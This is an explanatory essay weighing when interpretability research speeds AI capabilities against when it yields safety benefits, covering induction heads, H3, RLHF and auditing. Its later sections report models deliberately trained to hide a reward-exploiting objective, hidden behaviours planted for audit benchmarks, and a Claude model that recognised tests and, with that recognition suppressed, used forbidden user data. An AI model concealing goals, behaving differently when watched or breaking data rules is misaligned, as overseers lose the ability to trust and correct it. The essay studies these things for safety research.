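# The timing of interpretability's safety benefits and capability costs

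## What are the early costs and late benefits in dispute?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. These are hard to understand because a training procedure sets a model's billions of numbers, adjusting them until the outputs are good, without showing what each number does. Researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have put a lot of hope in interpretability, because a model that deceives its users may look harmless from the outside. Since about 2022, some of the same researchers have also asked whether the work does harm. Understanding models better could help companies build stronger ones immediately, while the protection may not matter until AI systems are dangerous. Defenders answer that the protection takes years to build, so the work has to start before the danger arrives.

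### One finding and one tool

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". It might have reached the answer in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or it might have met a similar sentence in training and memorised the ending.

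Examining single neurons couldn't settle this, because most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. So the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features", each rarely active and often matching a concept a person can name. They then traced how these features affected one another as the model produced its answer. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", strengthened features that favour the word "Austin". Such a chain is called a circuit. The model also used a memorised shortcut in parallel with this circuit.

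The trace describes the substitute model, so the team checked it against the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model gave other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, but only for one sentence in one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes.

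To build a probe, a researcher takes a few thousand texts sorted into two groups, such as true and false statements, and records the model's activations (the numbers its neurons produce while it processes a text). She then trains a simple classifier to tell the groups apart using those activations. The usual linear probe computes a score, w · h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are weights set in training. A high score puts a new text in the first group. Probes take almost no compute to run, so a developer can attach one to a working model as an alarm. A probe explains less than a circuit does, because it shows that the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use that information.

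The capability costs attributed to interpretability depend partly on how broadly the field is defined. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (McKernon and Shovelain, 2023) includes simple methods that vary a model's inputs and watch its outputs. Its first example of interpretability advancing capabilities is the Chinchilla paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on how the size of a model should grow with computing power. That paper did lead to a stronger model, but it relied on measuring models from the outside. If interpretability means explaining behaviour from internal workings, Chinchilla shouldn't be counted among its capability costs.

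### The dates involved

A capability spillover is a gain in what AI systems can do, or in how fast they improve, that results from research done for safety. The research might improve a system directly, give other people ideas, or speed up debugging. Critical systems are AI systems so capable that failing to align them (make them pursue the goals their developers intend) or oversee them could be catastrophic. There is no agreed test for when a system becomes critical. A timeline is a belief about when critical systems will arrive, best expressed as a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2035. Two people with the same median year can disagree widely about the chance of an early arrival.

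On the benefit side, the matching idea is the readiness date, when interpretability becomes good enough to make critical systems safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), hopes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that by then there will be something like a brain scan for models, with a high chance of finding faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it in audits, which examine a model for hidden goals or dangerous behaviour, usually before release. Readiness is probably more gradual than the word "date" suggests. Amodei thinks each advance lets researchers see somewhat more and improves the odds.

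How soon readiness can come depends on how much of the work is serial. Serial work consists of steps that must follow one another, so adding people cannot shorten it much. Parallel work can be divided among many people and done at the same time. The Dallas study includes both kinds. Researchers had to find a way to extract features before anyone could trace circuits between them, but once millions of features exist, a thousand people can share the job of naming them (or hand it to an AI system, as Anthropic has done). Work that is serial for today's laboratories may become less so later. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the means of dividing work and combining the results as a technology that improves, with teams of AI agents as a current example.

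### Where the dispute came from

The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people get around bans on profitable technologies, but can influence the order in which technologies arrive and should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones. He called this differential technological development, and his examples were developing vaccines before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines before the nanomachines themselves. The broader term, differential progress, covers any effort to advance protective knowledge relative to dangerous knowledge. Some AI researchers drew a rule from this idea: work that advances safety more than capabilities is good on balance. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, rejected the rule in *A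 note about differential technological development* (2022). He used a toy model of 1,000 person-years of research to argue that calendar time is the scarce resource, and that a favourable ratio of safety to capabilities progress cannot make up for losing it. A commenter on his post noted that Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika had recently urged machine-learning researchers, for somewhat different reasons, to minimise the capability side effects of safety work. The argument reached interpretability in 2023, when Soares, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), praised the field and asked its members to be ready to stop publishing. In July, McKernon and Shovelain advised researchers to pick safer topics or share results selectively. In August, *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023) questioned interpretability's safety benefits.

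The principle is hard to apply because people disagree about which technologies are defensive. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) notes that Bostrom's original paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying because it would help against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would classify it that way. He also cites missile shields and brain-computer interfaces, which some informed people call obviously defensive and others call obviously offensive. Interpretability fits his list rather well, because a method that helps an auditor see why a model lies can also help an engineer see why it fails at arithmetic.

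### The two arguments, step by step

The two sides disagree about whether interpretability research raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe on balance. McKernon and Shovelain give a short version of the worry that leaves out timing. Powerful AI threatens society, more powerful AI threatens it more, and interpretability can make AI more powerful, so interpretability can add to the threat. They grant that interpretability also improves safety, so this version cannot settle whether the net effect is good or bad. The version that includes timing tries to settle that question.

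1. Understanding how models work helps developers improve them.
2. Developers can use the findings at once, on the models they already have.
3. The improvements bring critical systems closer and leave less time for every kind of safety work.
4. Interpretability lowers the chance of catastrophe only once critical systems exist.
5. Work done long before then adds little to the protection available at that point.

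Early interpretability therefore costs time and gives little back. The reply runs as follows.

6. Making critical systems safe will take much better interpretability than anyone has now.
7. Better interpretability rests on a long chain of steps, most of which need the results of earlier ones.
8. Extra researchers who join late can shorten the chain only a little.
9. Critical systems will arrive sooner after the first clear warning than the chain can be completed.

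So work that begins near the end finishes too late.

The reply disputes the claim that early work adds little. If the steps must come in order, the first are worth as much as the last, even if they look useless at the time. This shows that starting late is bad, but not that starting early is good, because the worry could also be right, in which case interpretability would be a poor bet at any date. To show that the net effect is positive, a defender also has to show that the spillovers are small or that the benefits outweigh them. One commenter under Soares's 2023 post weighed the benefits against the spillovers by comparing two worlds five years on. One had capabilities six months further ahead and good tools for looking inside models available to everyone, while the other was six months slower and lacked the tools. He preferred the first, though someone who accepted his dates could still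 prefer the second.

Much of the rest can be checked, because it concerns when things happen. A historian of the field could test whether developers use findings at once by measuring the lag between an interpretability paper and a capability gain that draws on it. Soares doesn't claim that this lag is short. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He expected serious improvements only as the field succeeded, though still before it had made anyone safe. An absence of such improvements so far would therefore not refute his worry, which only requires the costs to come before the benefits.

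Whether the safety benefits arrive only with critical systems can also be tested, because auditors already examine models that fall short of critical. Amodei reports an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found it, and some of those teams made productive use of interpretability tools. This is weak evidence that benefits can come earlier, because a deliberately planted flaw is easier to find than one nobody knows about.

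The claim about the chain of steps can be checked against the field's history, and the camps don't divide over it as one would expect. In his 2022 post, Soares gave studying an AI's thinking with transparency tools as his clearest example of work that can be done in parallel. A commenter objected that working out how to interpret a given kind of model at all looks serial. If Soares is right, many researchers joining late could do a good part of the job, and the case for starting early weakens. The claim that warning will be short is a forecast, so nobody can check it in advance. People can only judge those who make such forecasts by how their earlier ones turned out.

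Other premises have little to do with dates. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* argues that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do it better without it. If that is true, the readiness date hardly matters. The claim that spillovers leave less time before powerful AI arrives is the hardest to test, because testing it requires a comparison with a world in which nobody did the research. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post doubted this claim, arguing that the arrival date depends almost entirely on scaling, meaning ever larger models and more computing power, and that interpretability barely affects it. McKernon and Shovelain concede that if very powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, interpretability becomes more valuable and less dangerous.

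Suppose, hypothetically, that critical systems are ten years away, the chain of steps takes eight years, and spillovers from early work bring the systems forward by one year. Work that starts now finishes in year eight, one year before the systems arrive. Work that starts in three years finishes in year eleven, which is too late even if waiting avoids every spillover. If spillovers instead bring the systems forward by three years, the systems arrive in year seven, so early work is also too late and everyone else working on safety loses three years. In general, early work is ready in time only if the chain takes no longer than the time to critical systems minus the time lost to spillovers.

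In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had set itself a nearer goal, to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. If AI arrived that early and interpretability took five to ten years, the tools would be at least three years late, even if interpretability research did nothing to speed up AI. The case for early work would then depend on his other claim, that partly finished tools already help.

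## When do interpretability findings speed up capabilities?

### The routes and their delays

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe three ways interpretability could make AI systems more capable. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a network, as in the Dallas study.) The first, which they call direct insight, is that a project might improve a model itself, for example if a change that makes a network easier to read also makes it better at its task. The second, motivation, is that a finding might give somebody else the idea for a new kind of model. The third is that interpretability tools might speed up the ordinary cycle of building, testing and fixing. An engineer who can see whether a model has learned a particular concept can adjust its training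 sooner than one who has to guess from its answers.

Hobbhahn and Chan put no dates on these routes, but the routes imply very different delays. A direct insight is available once its paper is published, and the only further delay is until someone tries it on a large model. They knew of no case where this had happened. Their closest example was work on a component called SoLU, which made networks somewhat easier to interpret with almost no loss in capability. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose opinions they included, thought that techniques which make a network easier to interpret tend to make it worse at its task.

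A finding takes longer to speed up capabilities when it does so by motivating a new design. An outside group has to read the finding, design something, train it and publish, which takes months. A large developer then has to trust the design enough to spend a lot of money on it, so a product could take years.

Faster iteration differs from the other routes. There is no gain until a tool is reliable, but after that the gain is immediate and recurs in every development cycle. Engineers and auditors need much the same tool, so most of the delay is the wait for interpretability to work at all. Companies seldom publish how they debug their models, so this route is also hard to see from outside and can't be measured by counting papers that cite interpretability work.

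### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

Motivation was the only one of the three routes with clear examples by April 2023. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two recent capability papers that drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads, and the researchers on both papers confirmed that this work had been a core motivation.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues), published on 8 March 2022, describes a type of attention head that completes repeated patterns. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the network design behind most large language models, that let it use information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words). If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head predicts B. For example, if "Ms Okafor" appears on page one, the model can guess "Okafor" when it next reads "Ms".

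On 28 December 2022, 295 days later, a group of researchers mostly at Stanford published a new architecture called H3. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to know why state space models trailed transformers at language. A state space model reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, in the form

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

where u_i is the current input, x_i is the summary so far, and A and B are matrices that training sets. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its work grows with the square of the text's length n. The work for a state space model grows roughly as n log n, which makes long texts far cheaper.

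To find out what these models lacked, Fu and colleagues built two small tests from the behaviour that Olsson and colleagues had described. In the induction test, a model reads 30 tokens, one of which is a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and must answer "2". Existing state space models did badly. Gated State Spaces, one of the better designs for language, scored 6.8% on the induction test, where random guessing scores 5%.

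Fu and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't remember what came just after a particular event, and couldn't compare tokens at different places in the text. They designed H3 to do both. Its output is

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where Q, K and V are three different projections of the input and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The "shift" model remembers the last few tokens, so when the layer reaches "2" it still knows that "a" came just before. The inner multiplication uses this to decide whether "2" goes into the "diagonal" model, which holds it for the rest of the sequence. The outer multiplication lets "2" out again only when the current token is "a".

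The table gives the test scores of two-layer models and the perplexity of 125-million-parameter models trained on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20.

| Design | Induction test (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
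|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | not given |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | not applicable |

On its own, H3 cut the gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4, a gain that plausibly traces back to induction heads. Its hybrid with two attention layers looks more like a capability advance, since it beat the transformer by a full point, but the induction finding explains little of that lead. Gated State Spaces, which fails the induction test almost completely, also beat the transformer once it had two attention layers, and came within 0.2 points of H3's hybrid. Most of the lead seems to have come from mixing attention layers with state space layers.

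The speed gains have even less to do with interpretability. H3 hybrids generated text 2.4 times faster than transformers because state space models need only their running summary to produce the next token, and because Fu and colleagues wrote a new algorithm, FlashConv, for running them efficiently on graphics chips. They scaled the hybrids to 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier. The hybrids had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size, and matched or beat them on a majority of the tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

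Nobody can say whether the group would have reached its result without Anthropic's paper. The group credits associative recall to a separate source and the multiplications to an earlier idea called linear attention, so it had other routes to that result. My best guess is that the induction work helped the group see where to look and saved it some time.

Hyena followed in February 2023, eleven months after the induction heads paper. It builds on H3, and Fu, Dao and their senior colleague Christopher Ré worked on both, so the two known cases are almost a single case. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post about H3, quotes Hyena's acknowledgements, which list research on the mechanisms of transformers among the things the work "would not have been possible without". Acknowledgements tend to give credit generously. Still, the finding stayed in use for some time, and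 *Zoology* (2023), a December paper on recall in efficient language models, cites the induction heads paper, H3 and Hyena.

None of this is known to have reached the strongest models. The case study predicts that the two papers will probably not shorten timelines much, and that this type of architecture is unlikely to become the state of the art. In a comment below it, Chan wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but he knew of none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models or held up as models were scaled. He attributed this to the Bitter Lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that build in human insight. Both judgements date from 2023, and the companies with the strongest models publish little about their architectures, so later use may have gone unreported.

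### Claims of gains since 2023

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for an August 2025 meeting held by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the broadest recent list of successes. It credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, naming H3 and BASED. It also credits causal abstraction, a method for matching a network's internals to a simpler causal model, with improving the steering of language models, and the discovery of register tokens with improving transformers for images. Its oldest example is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining an image classifier to find a better one. The delay was close to zero because the same researchers made both the finding and the improvement.

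Potts doesn't say how large any of these gains were, and none of his cases is a company's report that interpretability improved a product. H3 is still the case with the clearest measured gain. Many of the other cases also fall outside the dispute, because engineers who study a network to improve it are doing capabilities research.

Potts's most interesting example is positional encoding, which a transformer uses to keep track of the order of its tokens. He says researchers found the limits of early encodings by carefully studying the transformer and its learned representations, and that the better encodings that resulted helped make today's very long inputs possible. When somebody in the thread under the case study asked which additions to neural networks had survived scaling, the answers included improved positional encodings, residual connections and layer norm. If Potts is right, an insight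 gained from looking inside models reached the leading systems. But he calls this work interpretability only "in a broad sense", and it doesn't trace back to safety research.

There is little public evidence that interpretability speeds up iteration on models. In 2025 OpenAI found that GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. A good debugging tool ought to catch this sort of fault. Potts notes that OpenAI detected it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, with no publicly known use of circuits or activations. If interpretability had been speeding up development much by then, we would expect it to have helped here.

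This may change, because some people in the field now want it to. In 2023 Neel Nanda, who had helped write the induction heads paper, told Hobbhahn and Chan that he would feel sad about a field in which pushing hard to make models better was high-status. Two years later Potts advised his colleagues to "book some more concrete wins when it comes to improving models" and to diversify away from AI safety. Nobody was seeking the earlier spillovers, so they are weak evidence of what will happen when researchers try to produce them.

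### Costs that grow with usefulness

Hobbhahn and Chan are among those who take capability spillovers most seriously, but they don't quite believe that the spillovers come early. They think interpretability's effect on capabilities is likely proportional to its usefulness for alignment. On their view, the field may have produced few capability gains simply because it was too far behind the best models to be useful, and that could change once it catches up.

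Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher they asked, thought that detecting deception would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand in C, with no training, that works roughly as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He expected that much understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements, because engineers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork and he saw little sign that those architectures were near the limit of what the hardware and data allow.

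If the two effects are proportional, most of the spillover comes late. Suppose interpretability becomes twice as useful each year for five years, and each year's spillover is proportional to its usefulness that year. The yearly spillovers are then 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. Just over half of the total comes in the last year, and about a tenth comes in the first two years combined. Early work causes little spillover at the time, but it makes the large spillovers of the final years possible, so its defenders can't credit it with the late benefits without also counting those spillovers against it.

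The remaining worry is Soares's guess in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that serious capability gains would come before the field "saves us". He doesn't argue for this, but one plausible reason is that improving capabilities requires less. An engineer needs only one idea that works, and can find out from a training run within days or weeks whether it does. Ruling out deception takes tools that work across everything the model might do, including cases nobody has thought to test. The engineer will therefore probably succeed first. A commenter on the H3 case study added that any given advance is more likely to serve capabilities, because alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it.

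Another commenter there thought this doesn't follow. If a problem is easy because it has many solutions, one more may add nothing, while the first workable approach to a hard problem can help a lot. By this reasoning, interpretability could help alignment more precisely because alignment is harder. Who is right depends on whether capabilities researchers are short of ideas. While they can keep improving models by scaling and trial and error, an extra idea from interpretability helps them little. A commenter under Soares's post relayed the point that larger models make trial and error more expensive, which might push researchers to look for insights elsewhere, and interpretability is one of the obvious places.

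The participants cited few cases on either side. One commenter claimed that papers using interpretability for capabilities vastly outnumbered those using it for alignment. The commenter knew of only one novel alignment method that had come from interpretability, activation additions, which steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. In reply, others cited inference-time intervention, a similar technique, and attempts to edit facts inside models. These are small results, like H3, and they appeared at about the same time. That fits proportionality better than costs first, though a handful of papers can't establish either.

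That interpretability findings have had little visible effect on capabilities so far is also only weak evidence that future ones will be safe. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that the effects of research findings are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few findings account for most of the impact. Somebody who publishes five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major one would do. Their example of a major one is a breakthrough on superposition, the crowding of concepts into neurons that the Dallas study had to work around. It could greatly improve people's ability to understand language models, but could also lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computing power.

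### Why an acceleration may fade

A capabilities gain today doesn't bring critical systems forward by the same amount, because somebody else might have found it soon afterwards. Soares argued in 2022 that mainstream research is less likely to shorten timelines by a lot, since another group will probably have the same idea a few months or years later. He thought unusual research is less likely to shorten timelines at all, but may shorten them a lot if it does.

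Suppose a finding advances the frontier by g months of ordinary progress, and somebody else would have made it d months later. The frontier then stays g months ahead for d months, after which the lead fades, except for whatever people built with it in the meantime. Critical systems arrive g months early only if they arrive within those d months. A spillover in 2023 that others would have matched by 2025 barely speeds up critical systems that come in 2035. The same spillover a year before critical systems would bring them forward by the full g months. Fading therefore reduces the speedup from early findings much more than from late ones, as proportionality also does.

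Independent rediscovery is common. Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several catalogues of simultaneous invention into a list of 1,546 cases. But that list can't show how many ideas only one person found, and it doesn't give a value for d.

Paul Christiano gave a different reason for a speed-up to fade, in a defence of his own work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. He helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. RLHF isn't interpretability, but it is the best-known case of safety research used in a major product, ChatGPT. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) argued that avoiding RLHF would have slowed progress at first, then made it faster and more abrupt as people realised that they had been underestimating AI systems. Similarly, it argued,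 slowing spending on large training runs makes that spending grow faster later, from a lower base. Christiano expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

If a spillover persuades companies to spend more now, it uses up growth in spending that would otherwise have come later, so critical systems arrive earlier by less than the jump in progress suggests. This argument is convincing for investment and public attention, which people can bring forward only once, but less so for a better architecture, which saves computing power in every later training run.

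Christiano also guessed "wildly" that he had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps cut timelines to powerful AI by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days. He added this guess in a footnote long after he published the post. A critic in the comments had already estimated that ChatGPT alone led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, mostly because of RLHF, which suggests a much larger effect than a few days. Christiano replied that ChatGPT mattered because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were, and that they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He added in a separate comment that the team behind ChatGPT would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. His reply about timing is persuasive, although he was judging his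 own work.

### How many months?

Nobody has measured how much sooner critical systems will arrive because of interpretability, so any estimate has to come from comparison. The low estimate is zero, because the best-documented spillover, H3, improved a family of models that trailed the leaders, and no public evidence connects it to a frontier system. RLHF did reach a product with a huge audience, and Christiano guessed that his work on it brought critical systems forward by a few days. Ten times that, about a month, seems a generous upper bound for the effect of safety-motivated interpretability by 2025. That bound could be too low if companies were quietly using interpretability tools to debug their models, or if the critic was right that Christiano's guess was too low and it was off by more than a factor of ten.

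Future interpretability work could speed up capabilities more. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of an insight that cuts the computing power a model needs to a tenth. If developers otherwise multiply their effective computing power by five each year, that insight would equal about 17 months of progress (log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years). One commenter under Soares's post assumed that good, widely available tools would speed up capabilities by six months, which is well below that. The evidence is therefore consistent with a speedup of anywhere from zero to roughly a year and a half, though the top of the range would require a single very large insight that nobody else would have found before critical systems arrived.

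## When do the safety benefits arrive?

Defenders of interpretability need a safety benefit to weigh against any time lost to it, and the case for starting early depends on when that benefit arrives. If the benefit has a threshold, it arrives only when the tools can rule out deception reliably enough that a developer can trust a model when they find nothing wrong with it. Before then, the tools add no safety. If the benefit is incremental, each advance adds some safety, including the early ones. Amodei takes the incremental view, and wrote in 2025 that the race between interpretability and AI "is not an all-or-nothing matter".

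A scale of eight levels of interpretability, drawn up by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, illustrates the threshold view. According to the 2023 critique that doubted nearly all of interpretability's uses, only the top two levels offer any means against deception. The critique placed the field at level two, with negative results already at level four. If so, work on the lower levels gives no protection against deception until researchers reach level seven.

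The same tool can give either kind of benefit. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that her new model hides a dangerous goal. Her audit catches such a model with probability s and never flags a harmless one. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

0.1(1 − s) / (0.1(1 − s) + 0.9)

which is 5.3% if s is 50%, 1.1% if s is 90% and 0.1% if s is 99%.

If she releases every model that passes the audit, she releases fewer dangerous models each time s improves, so the benefit is incremental. If she refuses to release any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, a clean audit can't change her decision until s reaches about 91%, so the benefit arrives only at that threshold. Companies now release powerful models several times a year without any guarantee that the risk is that low, so the incremental case describes the present better, though it assumes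 that the company acts on an alarm. A weak audit can also do harm if a cautious developer overrates it and releases a model she would otherwise have held back.

Finding a fault in a model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe lowers the chance of one only if the tools, or what people learned by using them, make later models safer.

### The audit exercise of 2025

The exercise that Amodei mentioned, in which teams looked for a planted flaw, is the best-known evidence that interpretability already helps. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that Anthropic trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use to rate answers during training. The researchers taught it about 52 fictional biases of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't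 belong in the dish, and then trained it to conceal this objective when asked. Building the model took several months.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed despite extensive efforts.

It's hard to tell how much of this success came from interpretability, because the three winning teams had the training data as well as the weights. Researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features like those in the Dallas study, and found features that were active when the model was considering its hidden objective, even on innocuous questions. But one of the most striking techniques didn't use the model's internals. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of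 its own reply, the simulated user sometimes revealed the objective, because the concealment training had covered only the model's role as an assistant. The result is good evidence that access matters, but four teams and one model are too few to determine which kind of access mattered most.

People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers report that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to finding the goal. They also used the game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate the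 agents' ability.

A later tool separates the two kinds of access. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn a list of activations into a written description, and a second to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original list h and the rebuilt list ĥ, on the reasoning that a description which allows an accurate rebuild must contain much of the information in the activations. The trained tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variance.

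AI agents with this tool found the root cause of the planted misalignment more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed without the training data. This is the clearest sign so far that examining a model's internals can add to what other auditing methods provide. It matters for outside auditors, who may never see a company's training data. However, the result comes from Anthropic's researchers testing their own tool on a model their colleagues had deliberately misaligned for auditors to investigate. The tool's descriptions also contain false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. The researchers therefore read them for themes and repeated claims, and checked their conclusions by other methods.

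### Internal evidence in system cards

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often recognised when it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, it called out the evaluators for testing it or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

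Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to get round this. The researchers found features and other directions in the model's activations that related to being tested, including a feature for "fake or suspicious content" that became more active on test prompts during training. They suppressed these directions and ran the tests again. In one test, the model had to improve a content filter under competitive pressure, and had access to real user data marked "do not use". It normally left out all 4.1 million samples, but with that feature suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the policy.

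Suppression made the model mention being tested less often, and it increased misbehaviour in some kinds of test but not others. An earlier snapshot of the model reacted more strongly to suppression than the final one, which suggests that some of the improvement during training had nothing to do with recognising tests. Even with suppression, the final model behaved about as well as its predecessors or better. The features predicted only a small part of the variation in behaviour from one trial to the next, and nobody yet knows the mechanism.

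Behavioural tests alone could not easily have shown that some, but not all, of the model's good behaviour depended on it noticing the test. Anthropic recommended that audits using a model's internals become a standard part of testing before release. It also wrote that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests wouldn't be enough, and that it needed more realistic tests.

Anthropic has kept using evidence from model internals in later system cards. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tried several interpretability methods as practical tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For Claude Sonnet 5, it reported that the model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

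The safety audit of Opus 4.6 also produced a public example of interpretability speeding up ordinary debugging. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of the activations, which suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The gain is small, but this kind of spillover from safety work into capabilities was missing from the public record in 2025.

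### Probes in a deployed product

The most practical benefit so far comes from probes, one of the simplest methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the deployment of such probes in publicly used versions of Gemini.

Having a second language model read every request could double the cost of running the service. A probe avoids this cost by reusing activations the first model has already produced. The probe Kramár and colleagues chose was about as accurate as a monitor built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two monitors. If the probe's score is very low, the request goes through. If it is very high, the system blocks the request or takes some other precaution. The language model judges only the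 cases in between. A combination that sent 8% of requests to the language model had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

Getting there took more than attaching a standard probe. The usual linear probe averages its score over all the tokens of a text,

(1/n) Σ w · x_j

where x_j is the list of activations at token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 50-token message the average is 3.4, and a probe that fires above zero raises an alarm. If the same request sits inside a 10,000-token document, the average is about −0.98 and the probe stays silent. Kramár and colleagues' probe instead takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the length of the document no longer dilutes the score. Even so, the improvements did little against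 attackers who adapt to the monitor.

This benefit has already arrived in a stronger sense than the benefit from audits. Kramár and colleagues write that frontier models can already significantly increase what malicious users are able to do, so a monitor that blocks some of those users lowers a present risk. But the probes look for misuse by people, not deception by the model. Researchers introduced linear probes in 2016, and deploying them didn't require the field's harder work on features or circuits. The probes therefore do little to justify a long research programme on circuits.

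### The case that interpretability will not find deception

The 2023 critic, who thought other methods would usually do better than interpretability, also predicted that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a model, it would be far more likely to have used ordinary prompting than interpretability alone. One argument for this is that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about deception when somebody examines it. It may behave well under supervision simply because that is a good policy, and turn to something worse only when an opportunity arises. In that case, its activations might contain no deceptive plan to detect.

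Another argument is that listing all of a model's features and checking them for danger wouldn't be enough to tell whether the model is dangerous, because that depends on what the model can do with many features together. A feature that responds to guns, for example, may belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising guns.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the critic's main claim in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, Meta's open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. By only chatting with the model, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Three tools that used another language model to write varied prompts raised this to between 51.6%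 and 58.0%. No interpretability tool did as well overall.

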